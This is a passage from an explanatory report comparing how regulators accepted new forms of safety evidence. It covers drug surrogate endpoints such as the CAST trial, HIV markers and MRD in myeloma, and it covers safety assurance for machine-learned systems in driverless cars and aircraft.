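The conditions are hard to check, as Molenberghs (2002) points out, and they match Prentice's own definition only when the endpoints are yes-or-no events. Checking even the first condition requires a trial that recorded both the surrogate and the true outcome, which is the kind of trial the surrogate was supposed to replace. A small trial may also fail to detect a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning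 trials, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Statisticians now often pool several trials to check whether individual patients with better readings live longer, and whether the treatments that improve readings most also improve survival most. The toxic heart drug would pass the first check. Only the second could reveal the danger, and only if someone had counted deaths in trials of similar drugs.

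### The CAST trial, 1987 to 1991

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many premature beats. Doctors in the 1980s reasoned that suppressing these beats would save lives. The FDA approved two drugs that suppressed the beats, flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986, without evidence that patients taking the drugs lived longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to supply that evidence. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and checked whether the premature beats subsided. The beats subsided in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. Only these patients, who had all responded well on the surrogate, went on to the main comparison, in which the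 investigators randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients taking the drugs and 26 among 743 taking a placebo. The moricizine part continued until August 1991, when the investigators also stopped it early because of excess deaths.

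The drugs had caused more of the problem they were meant to prevent. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats came to 33 on the two drugs and nine on placebo. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of such a death to begin with. Two years later, the investigators' paper *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) still listed the mechanism behind the extra deaths as unknown.

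CAST is about as strong as evidence against a surrogate can be, because the trial was randomised and measured death directly. It also shows that a surrogate can be accepted without being valid. The biological reasoning was plausible and premature beats did correlate with sudden death, but neither was enough to predict how the drugs would affect survival. Establishing that required a trial that counted deaths.

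### HIV: from CD4 counts to viral load

In the same years, the FDA was under pressure to rely more on surrogates. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys white blood cells called CD4 cells, and patients with few left are in danger of fatal infections. The FDA approved the first effective drug, zidovudine, in March 1987 after a trial in which 19 of 137 patients on placebo died, compared with one of 145 on the drug. CD4 counts also rose in the patients on the drug.

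Zidovudine had serious side effects and stopped working for many patients, who had little time to wait for alternatives. In October 1988 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs. In October 1991 the agency approved didanosine largely because it raised CD4 counts, before trials had established whether it kept people alive or well. A trial published in August 1992 then found that patients who switched from zidovudine to didanosine had fewer new AIDS illnesses or deaths than those who stayed on zidovudine.

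The FDA turned this improvised approach into a general rule in December 1992. Under "accelerated approval", a company with a drug for a serious or life-threatening disease can rely on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and if those trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the drug through a faster procedure than usual. The agency thus lowered the initial standard for surrogates but made acceptance provisional.

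Doubts about CD4 counts followed within months. The Concorde trial, run in Britain, Ireland and France, assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to take zidovudine immediately or to wait until they fell ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts by about 30 cells per microlitre relative to waiting, and the difference lasted. But after three years, 18 per cent of each group had developed AIDS or died. Survival was 92 per cent with immediate treatment and 94 per cent with deferred, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

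The Concorde investigators, who published early results in 1993 and a full report in 1994, warned against the uncritical use of CD4 counts as a surrogate. Their warning seems right, but the trial tested only one drug, zidovudine, to which the virus often became resistant, and the rise in CD4 counts was small. Low counts still predicted well which patients were in danger. The trial mainly showed that a modest rise on zidovudine did not guarantee a lasting benefit.

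Researchers soon had a better measurement, viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. It is closer to the cause of the disease than a count of the cells the virus has damaged. In 1996 an analysis of a trial in American veterans estimated that a large early fall in viral load accounted for 59 per cent of zidovudine's benefit. Under Prentice's first condition, the figure should be 100 per cent. The trial was too small to estimate this share precisely, so the result was encouraging but did not prove that viral load accounted for all of the benefit.

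An FDA advisory committee backed viral load in July 1997, and the agency issued final guidance in October 2002. Companies could get accelerated approval with 24 weeks of viral load results. With 48 weeks, they could get full approval, which this surrogate had not supported at first.

Urgency and provisional approval explain much of this speed, but the rapid course of the disease also helped. People with advanced HIV fell ill or died soon enough for trials to test a surrogate within a few years, so researchers could discover that CD4 counts were a weak surrogate and replace them.

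### Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma

Researchers get much slower feedback in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. According to the FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), newly diagnosed patients now typically live seven to 10 years. For a long time companies won accelerated approval by showing that a drug shrank the cancer in enough patients. But modern treatments already do this in more than 90 per cent of newly diagnosed patients, so a better drug can barely raise the figure, and a trial would need a huge number of patients to detect the difference.

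Minimal residual disease (MRD) is the cancer that remains after treatment seems to have removed it. A laboratory tests a bone marrow sample with a method that can find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones. If the test finds none, the patient is "MRD-negative". Two drugs that both produce apparent remissions in nearly everyone may differ a good deal in the share of patients who become MRD-negative.

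An international group of myeloma specialists standardised the definition of MRD-negativity in 2016, and a pooled analysis published in 2017 linked it to longer survival. Several groups later pooled data from clinical trials, and the FDA did its own analysis. After reviewing these results on 12 April 2024, the FDA's cancer drug advisory committee unanimously supported MRD as an endpoint for accelerated approval. The link was strong for individual patients but weaker for treatment effects compared across trials. By Prentice's reasoning, the comparison across treatments matters more to a regulator deciding on a new drug. The evidence therefore supported accelerated approval, which requires that an endpoint be "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, better than it would have supported full approval.

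The FDA published guidance in January 2026 as a draft marked "Not for implementation". Companies and other commenters asked the FDA to add more examples and extend the guidance to other blood cancers (Craven, 2026, *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*). The FDA's website still lists it as a draft.

Several of the draft's limits follow from the idea that a surrogate is valid only for certain patients and treatments. The FDA finds too little evidence to use MRD for maintenance therapy or for early, "smouldering" disease. It also warns that the pooled analyses included no trials of CAR T-cell therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells, so nobody knows whether the results apply to those therapies.

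Other recommendations make it harder to get a flattering result. A company must choose its threshold and the time of measurement in advance. It must also count patients with missing results in the total, so that losing samples from patients who did badly would not raise the success rate. It should finish enrolling patients before it analyses MRD, because people in the control group might drop out if they heard the new drug was ahead.

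The agency used the measure without waiting for a final version. On 13 August 2026 it gave accelerated approval to iberdomide, combined with two other drugs, for patients with previously treated myeloma. FDA (2026) based the decision on the first 420 patients in a randomised trial. On iberdomide, 41 per cent had a complete response and were MRD-negative, compared with 21 per cent on a standard combination. The manufacturer, Bristol Myers Squibb, describes this as the first approval on such a basis in relapsed or resistant myeloma.

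The claim is narrower than it may sound. In January the FDA had approved a daratumumab combination for newly diagnosed patients after a trial that measured MRD. That trial also had results for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, so the approval depended less on MRD. HMP Global Learning Network reports a hazard ratio of 0.60, meaning that patients on the new combination progressed or died at 60 per cent of the rate of the others.

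For iberdomide, the confirmation came from the same trial, which continued after the MRD analysis. Bristol Myers Squibb has since announced a hazard ratio of 0.49 for progression-free survival among 800 patients. The median time to progression or death was 42 months on iberdomide and 20 months on the standard combination. The 42-month figure is less certain because half the patients had been followed for less than 23 months. The hazard ratio is better evidence, and it suggests that MRD correctly predicted the direction of the effect for a drug of a new class.

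It is still unknown whether patients live longer. Iberdomide can cause blood clots, heart attacks and fatal infections, none of which show up in a bone marrow sample. Surrogates don't capture effects like these, so the FDA asks in its draft that every randomised trial track overall survival, at least as a check on safety.

### Dating the surrogates

| Milestone | CD4 count | Viral load | MRD in myeloma |
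|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1987, zidovudine trial | 1996, veterans' trial | 2017, pooled analysis |
| First use | 1991, didanosine | By 1996 | 2026 |
| Recognition | 1992, accelerated approval rule | 2002, final guidance | 2026, in draft only |
| Quality standard | Not clearly dated | 2002, same guidance | 2016, international criteria |
| Requirement | Never | 2002, central to approval | Never |
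| Lead time | 5 years | 6 years | At least 9 years |

The demonstration dates are the most debatable, because a surrogate needs outcome data as well as a working laboratory test, and those data accumulate gradually. The 1992 rule recognised surrogates in general, not CD4 counts in particular. For viral load, the lead time falls to one year if the committee's support in 1997 counts as recognition. For MRD, it falls to three years if the FDA's broader guidance of January 2020 on blood cancers counts, but myeloma researchers still needed the committee's support, which they won four years later.

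The suppression of premature heartbeats has no lead time because CAST discredited it as a substitute for survival before the FDA had issued any general policy on it. It was first used in 1985, and CAST came four years later.

### How often later trials confirm a benefit

Provisional approval depends on later trials to confirm that the drug benefits patients. In the early years, companies often started these trials late or never finished them, and patients had little reason to join a trial if they could already get the drug. Congress has since allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and the myeloma draft makes this the normal expectation.

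*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 of them (43 per cent) improved survival or quality of life. Another 19 had not shown such a benefit, and seven had no results yet.

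The 19 drugs may still have been useful. Patients in a control group often take the new drug once their cancer grows, which can hide an effect on survival, and the FDA also counts longer progression-free survival as a benefit in many cancers. But the agency had converted 29 of the 46 to full approval, although only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. Of all 48 conversions in the study, including those of some drugs approved later, 28 relied on another surrogate, such as progression-free survival or tumour response. In those cases, the follow-up evidence still left open whether the drug helped patients live longer or better.

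## Learned systems in cars and aircraft: cases still under way

Regulators of cars and aircraft are still deciding what evidence they will accept for the safety of software built with machine learning. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a model's settings, often millions of them, until its outputs match a large set of examples, so nobody writes the resulting software line by line. A United Nations (UN) forum approved global rules for driverless cars in June 2026, but governments can still block the binding version. The main aviation standard is still a draft, seven years after work on it began.

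### Why learned components are hard to assess

DO-178 expects developers to trace code to detailed requirements. Developers of a camera system that has to recognise pedestrians cannot do this, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) calls this missing specification a "semantic gap".

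The training examples have to serve as the detailed requirements. If very few examples show people in wheelchairs, the model may fail to recognise such people, and an engineer inspecting the code would find nothing wrong.

Some of the usual checks, such as test coverage, are uninformative for neural networks. A network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one photograph can exercise almost all the code and reveal very little about how the model will handle the next. Mathematical proof needs a precisely stated property, so the semantic gap limits it too. Testing on more images helps, but *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written to advise Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, points out that defects can lie between the test cases.

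Retraining a model makes earlier safety evidence less useful. If developers add 10,000 pictures of wheelchair users and train the model again, most of its parameters may change, and the new model might do worse on cyclists, whom the old one recognised reliably. The developers can't test only the part they fixed, because the model has no separate part for recognising wheelchair users. A model that keeps learning after approval is even harder to assure, since its behaviour may drift from what the regulator assessed.

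### What driving can show

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to ignore how the software works and count crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving this would take. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same 3/n bound that applies to flight software, a fleet has to drive this far without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher:

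2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, assuming nobody dies. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. As in aviation, the software must also stay the same throughout, and the test must resemble real use.

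Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can produce useful figures on them sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, covers Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, with no human driver aboard. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

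These differences are too large to dismiss, but the researchers worked for Waymo and had to estimate the human rates from police records, which miss many minor crashes. Serious injuries were rare, so the 85 per cent figure is imprecise. The cars also drove mostly on city streets in mild climates, and Waymo updated the software during the period, so the miles cover more than one version of the system.

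The study also covers too few miles to establish how often the cars kill people. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could easily have had none. The injury rate is in effect a surrogate endpoint for the death rate. It is probably a good one, since most of what prevents an injury also prevents a death, but it might not reveal a rare software fault that caused only very severe crashes.

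### Safety cases for driverless cars

A regulator that has to decide before enough miles have been driven needs other evidence. In April 2020 the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case. It lists topics the safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. This makes it a quality standard in the sense used for the earlier cases.

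UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking the safety case once the cars are on the road, using "safety performance indicators". Locherer and colleagues give the example of a system that detects people. If it misses someone in more than five successive camera frames, the developer learns that a claim in the safety case may be false, perhaps before anyone is hurt.

Two months later, in June 2020, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping. It applied at first only to motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with a driver ready to take over. A manufacturer had to submit its safety documentation for audit and pass tests on a track and on the road. The regulation also modelled a competent human driver, who takes 0.75 seconds to react to a car cutting in and then brakes hard. The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver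 could have avoided. German authorities approved a Mercedes-Benz system under these rules in December 2021, and by the following summer the UN had adopted an amendment raising the speed limit to 130 kilometres per hour.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, of August 2022, went further and covered vehicles with no driver. It accepts audits, track and road tests, and simulations that the manufacturer has shown to be credible, and it requires reports once the vehicles are in service. It gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative level of acceptable risk. Confirming that rate from driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The regulation at first limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. Driving 10 hours a day, 1,500 vehicles would need five and a half years to reach 30 million hours, so in practice approval has to rest mostly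 on the other evidence.

### The UN vote of June 2026

The UN's new rules extend this approach to much of the world. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that one committee adopted a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and another established a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States.

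Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, calls the safety case the text's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must state where and in what conditions the car will operate, and argue from evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk there. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, open to independent audit, that starts in development and continues once the cars are in use. Authorities can demand further tests if they doubt the evidence.

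The performance requirements are general and set no numerical limits. One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the car has to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, would let each manufacturer explain how it defines such a driver, and would not presume any one approach to be better than another. Regulation 157 could specify a reaction time because it covered a few motorway situations. A car that drives everywhere meets too many situations for such a simple model, so the wider rules leave more to the reviewer's judgement.

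China's representative told the working group in January that her country's regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Those provisions may partly address the worry that manufacturers can choose a comparison that suits them.

Neither text has settled the matter in law. The UN Regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News reported that the rules would probably take effect in about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's members do.

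The Global Technical Regulation has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it into national law, and Sidley expects the United States "almost certainly will not". American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A requirement to persuade a reviewer that risk is reasonable fits badly with that system. Waymo could therefore drive its 56.7 million miles without a federal regulator first accepting a safety case.

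### EASA's guidance for aircraft

Aviation regulators approve equipment before it flies, so they have had to consider machine learning earlier in a product's life. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. That year, it and the company Daedalean studied whether existing guidance could apply to neural networks in safety-critical avionics. According to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the agency used findings from this project and a second one in its first usable guidance on machine learning, which it released for consultation in April 2021.

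The two projects developed the idea of "learning assurance". Since engineers cannot trace a network's parameters to requirements, they have to justify the steps that produced them. They must show that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, that they kept separate data for testing, and that the model performs well in situations that were not in its training data. DO-178 already relies on this kind of process evidence for code, and learning assurance extends it to data and training.

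EASA sorts AI applications into three levels. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works alongside one, and a Level 3 system may operate with nobody present. EASA published the first issue of its concept paper, covering Level 1, in December 2021 and the second, covering Levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. Both dealt with models that developers train before use and then leave unchanged. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue in June that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August.

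Concept papers show applicants what EASA is likely to want, but they are not rules. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025, as the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) notes. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal that covers AI assistance and human-AI teams. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them. If EASA adopts it, companies will have a general basis for using learning assurance as evidence.

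### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

Companies will also need detailed instructions. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write them. The document has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee began by listing the problems with using the existing standards, and published the list in April 2021.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a narrow first edition of the standard. That edition will cover only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude functions above Level C, whose failure could kill someone, so a company could not use it for a system that lands an airliner.

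The limit to Level C makes the problem much easier. A learned model that reads runway markings will always misread some of them, so its developer has to say how often. SAE International and EUROCAE therefore treat a learned model's safety as meeting performance thresholds while tolerating some errors. This requires measuring failure rates, which DO-178 did not require. But the tolerable rate at Level C is about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n bound, a tester could support that figure with 300,000 hours without failure, or about four months on 100 computers, if the test conditions were realistic. At Level A the same test would take 10,000 times as long.

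Even this limited edition is late. SAE's reviewers submitted about 1,800 comments in a ballot that closed in April 2025. EUROCAE's website earlier gave a publication target of December 2025, and by August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked examples and other supporting material to follow in June 2027. A study of reinforcement learning is also due in June 2027, so a standard that covers it is presumably further off.

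The FAA set out its plans in 2024 in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during use, and proposes to start with learned AI in lower-risk applications. It describes how the agency intends to develop assurance methods but does not specify which evidence the FAA will accept from applicants.

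All these documents concentrate on fixed models because a reviewer can then assess one specific version of the software. The restriction addresses drift during use, but it does not address the semantic gap or reduce the assurance work that retraining requires. An airline supplier that improves its model every month would have to show each time that the old evidence still applied or produce new evidence.

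### A trial run for nuclear regulators

British nuclear regulators have tried to work out their position on AI before anyone submits an application. In a "regulatory sandbox", companies discuss with regulators what evidence a realistic proposal would need, without asking for approval. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency tested the process on two uses of AI in 2023, and ran a larger project in 2025 and 2026 with companies including Sellafield and Rolls-Royce Submarines.

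The second project examined two systems that use supervised learning to interpret images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that the participants found no fundamental reason the proposals would conflict with existing rules. Under British nuclear law, an operator can choose its own methods if its safety case shows it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulators therefore may not need a new rule for machine learning, though they would still need to agree on what counts as good evidence.

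The report is explicitly not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would judge any real application. The sandbox therefore doesn't count as first use or recognition. It may still shorten the wait for both, because ONR is using these projects to train its staff, and a shortage of qualified reviewers delayed PRA in the United States.

### Dates so far

| Milestone | Safety cases and audits for automated driving | Learning assurance in aviation |
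|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | No agreed date | Trial projects from 2020, none at full scope |
| First use | 2021, motorway lane-keeping | No clear case |
| Recognition | 2020, lane-keeping; 2022, driverless vehicles in the EU | Open: EASA proposal of 2025 |
| Quality standard | 2020, UL 4600 | Open: draft due December 2026 |
| Requirement | 2022, driverless vehicles in the EU; UN Regulation open until 2027 | Open |
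| Years so far | 10, from the start of UN work in 2016 | 7, from the start of the joint committee in 2019 |

The driving case gives no clear measure of the time from first use to regulatory recognition, because companies have published outlines of their safety cases but seldom the complete documents. Regulators also adopted Regulation 157 before granting the first approval under it, so recognition came before first use.

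Even the ten-year figure is debatable. Canada's representative traced the UN work back a decade, but the earliest part of it concerned automatic steering functions. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, gives a figure of five years for work on the new regulations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives two years for intensive drafting. Once drafting was under way, the UN kept to its timetable. In 2024, Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* reported that UN officials said the rules could be ready by mid-2026.

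The nuclear sandbox has run for three years since its pilot. Aviation has had no full demonstration in the seven years, so its lead time has not yet started under the definition used for the other cases. If the joint standard comes out in December as planned, a company could begin to use it for a fixed model whose failure would not kill anyone, but the company would still have no agreed standard for a learned system that lands the aircraft.

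## What the cases have in common and where they differ

There are ten methods across the five fields, counting each drug measurement separately. In the table below, numbers in brackets are years since demonstration, and "open" marks a step that regulators have not completed.

| Method | Demonstration | First use | Recognition | Quality standard | Requirement | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
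| PRA, US nuclear | 1975 | 1984 (9) | 1995 (20) | 2002 (27) | 1989, new standard designs (14) | 20 years |
| Development evidence, DO-178 | No single event | Not clearly dated | 1982 | 1982 | Never formally | No start date |
| Proof in place of unit tests | 2002 | 2006 (4) | 2013 (11) | 2011 (9) | Never | 11 years |
| Offshore safety cases | 1981, Norway | By 1995 (14) | 1992 (11) | Incomplete in 1995 | 1992 (11) | 11 years |
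| CD4 count | 1987 | 1991 (4) | 1992 (5) | Not clearly dated | Never | 5 years |
| Viral load | 1996 | By 1996 (0) | 2002 (6) | 2002 (6) | 2002 (6) | 6 years |
| MRD in myeloma | 2017 | 2026 (9) | Open | 2016 (−1) | Never | Unfinished, at least 9 years |
| Suppression of premature heartbeats | None | 1985 | Never | Never | Never | Failed |
| Safety cases for automated driving | No agreed date | 2021 | 2020, lane-keeping; 2022, EU driverless | 2020 | 2022, EU; UN rules open | No start date |
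| Learning assurance, aviation | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Not yet begun |

Only five of the ten have a completed lead time: 5, 6, 11, 11 and 20 years. The median, or middle value, is 11.

In most cases, regulators relied on a method in a particular decision before they wrote a general policy on it. The gap was 11 years for PRA, seven for proof, one for CD4 counts and at least six for viral load. For safety cases, the policy came first, both offshore and in automated driving, probably because few companies will write such a long document before a regulator has said it will accept one.

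Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and medicine also kept asking for some of their older evidence: deterministic analysis, tests and survival data.

### Why some methods moved faster

A major accident can speed up acceptance. Safety cases became compulsory offshore four years after Piper Alpha, although other regulators had used them for decades. Three Mile Island sped up the acceptance of PRA much less. The NRC used PRA in a rule within five years of the accident but took another 11 to endorse its general use. Both accidents discredited existing practice, but the British government could copy a system that other regulators were already running, while the NRC's own reviewers had just criticised PRA's numbers.

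Importing a method from another industry therefore seems to help, but importing the technique seems to save less time than importing a way of reviewing it. PRA was partly an import too. By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had fault-tree tools that suited reactors, according to the NRC's short history, but the AEC could not import a regulator's experience of judging the results. Proof also gained little from already being recognised by standards in other industries.

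Whether a new method had a rival explains more of the table. RTCA wrote DO-178 in 20 months when nobody could measure the failure rate of flight software, and the FDA accepted CD4 counts when people with HIV had few other drugs to wait for. PRA competed with deterministic rules and formal proof competed with unit tests, and both took over a decade to win acceptance. Learned systems in aircraft don't fit this pattern. No established method can assure a neural network, yet regulators have worked on one for years without adopting it. They lose little by waiting because airlines can keep flying with conventional software.

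The NRC acknowledged in 1995 that a shortage of reviewers who understood PRA had delayed its acceptance. But formal proof was also slow to win acceptance, even with experts involved. The subgroup behind DO-333 included FAA staff and Airbus specialists and still needed about five years. HSE began assessing offshore safety cases before anyone had written proper guidance on drilling-rig QRAs. A regulator's expertise probably affects how well it reviews the evidence more than when it first agrees to review it.

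Operating data mattered most in medicine. HIV trials could test a surrogate within a few years, whereas good evidence on MRD accumulates slowly. Early reactor studies also had little operating data, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* notes that operating experience has since grown enormously. But DO-178 won acceptance without data on failure rates. Waymo has plenty of driving data, yet no federal regulator has formally accepted a safety case based on it.

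An agreed quality standard helped formal proof win acceptance from the FAA, which recognised it 19 months after DO-333 was published. Elsewhere, such a standard was neither necessary nor sufficient. The NRC endorsed PRA seven years before engineers agreed on a standard for it, and MRD has had an agreed definition since 2016 but still has no final guidance.

A sponsor can pay for the evidence a new method needs, but its involvement also gives reviewers a reason to distrust that evidence. Airbus expected proof to cut its verification costs, so it had a reason to spend years on tools, negotiations and committee meetings. The AEC also had a strong interest in PRA, but its wish to reassure the public backfired by giving critics an easy target. The NRC's historian thinks PRA did better once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

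Provisional approval let the FDA accept CD4 counts in five years, because the agency could withdraw a drug if later trials gave disappointing results. The same arrangement has been available throughout MRD's history, but MRD still took nine years to reach first use. The option to reverse a decision is more useful when the evidence that might justify reversing it will arrive soon.

Five completed lead times are too few to separate eight explanations. In the case of the HIV surrogates, patients were desperate, there were few rival treatments, results came quickly and approval was provisional, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The lack of a usable alternative and the speed of feedback seem to be the best-supported explanations, but two or three more cases could easily change this.

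### Did speed cost validity?

If slow regulators were filtering out bad methods, we would expect the methods accepted quickly to be worse, and some were. The two drugs for suppressing premature heartbeats turned out to increase deaths. CD4 counts won recognition in five years and soon proved to be a weak surrogate.

Viral load took only a year longer to win acceptance and had better evidence behind it. DO-178 is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much of flight software's good safety record is due to the guidance. Offshore safety cases probably made platforms safer, but nobody has measured by how much.

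The slow cases are not clearly better. Some of PRA's 20 years went into improving the method, but nobody can directly check its estimates for severe accidents even today. Part of the delay in accepting proof was only a wait for unrelated supplements.

Authorities have sometimes required a method before they knew whether it worked. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) gives the example of Britain's Ministry of Defence, which insisted on formal methods for safety-critical software despite little evidence of how much they helped. Software engineers did not agree on what counted as a formal method. A company could have met the requirement without anyone learning whether its software was safer.

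What happened after acceptance seems to matter more than how long acceptance took. CAST exposed the harm from the heartbeat drugs within four years of their first use because it counted deaths. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives a more encouraging example. In 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced the protein beta-amyloid in the brain. The FDA granted full approval once later trial data were available.

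This protection works only if someone does the later trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that companies increasingly rely on unvalidated surrogates outside accelerated approval, the programme that requires them to confirm the benefit afterwards. In nuclear power or offshore oil, a regulator can't accept a doubtful method for five years and expect the accident record to show whether it works.

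### Two averages of 17 years

People who study how research reaches practice often quote an average of 17 years. The figure appears independently in software and in medicine, mostly by coincidence.

The software figure comes from a 1985 study by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle. They took 14 case studies by specialists, on subjects from the Unix operating system to methods of estimating software costs, and dated each technology's progress through six phases, from basic research to "popularization". The milestones in that last phase were reaching 40 and 70 per cent of the relevant community. Pfleeger reports that a technology typically took 15 to 20 years to get from a formulated concept to the point where it could be popularised. The shortest took 11 years and the longest 23, with an average of 17.

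*Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) shows how far each of the 14 technologies had progressed. Only six had reached the last phase by 1985, so a full maturation time could be measured for at most six. Formal verification, the field that includes Airbus's proofs, was not one of them. Pfleeger also objects that Redwine and Riddle were imprecise about what counted as a technology, because they mixed products, processes and standards.

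Redwine and Riddle start counting much earlier than a demonstration. Counted from Hoare's paper, for example, proof took 44 years, not 11. They also found that a technology, once developed, took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. That period starts at about the right point to compare with lead time, but it ends when the technology is available to practitioners, not when a regulator approves it. Approval and wide use can come years apart, as the slow uptake of DO-333 showed.

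They also found that a recognised and crucial need could make adoption almost immediate, which fits how quickly regulators in these cases moved when they had no rival method. They thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timetable from those of others, so using their average as a forecast would go against their own advice.

In medicine, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that few of them measured the same thing. Three sources arrived at 17 years by different routes:

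- Balas and Boren, in 2000, added up published estimates for separate stages between original research and use in practice. One of those estimates was itself a range of six to 13 years. Allowing for that range gives a total of anywhere from 17 to 23 years.
- Grant and colleagues, in 2003, started with five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the research back through four generations of citations. This took 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three.
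- Wratschko, in 2009, gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. The average was 12.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the studies may agree partly because records and memories go back only so far, which makes longer delays hard to trace. Only one study in their review measured the time until doctors used the research. The average also hides wide differences between treatments. Experts took six years to make clot-dissolving drugs a standard recommendation after a heart attack, while lidocaine, given as a precaution, was widely used for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

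The 17-year figure remains in use despite this criticism. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written during the pandemic, treated it as the normal wait and compared it with a hoped-for 17 months.

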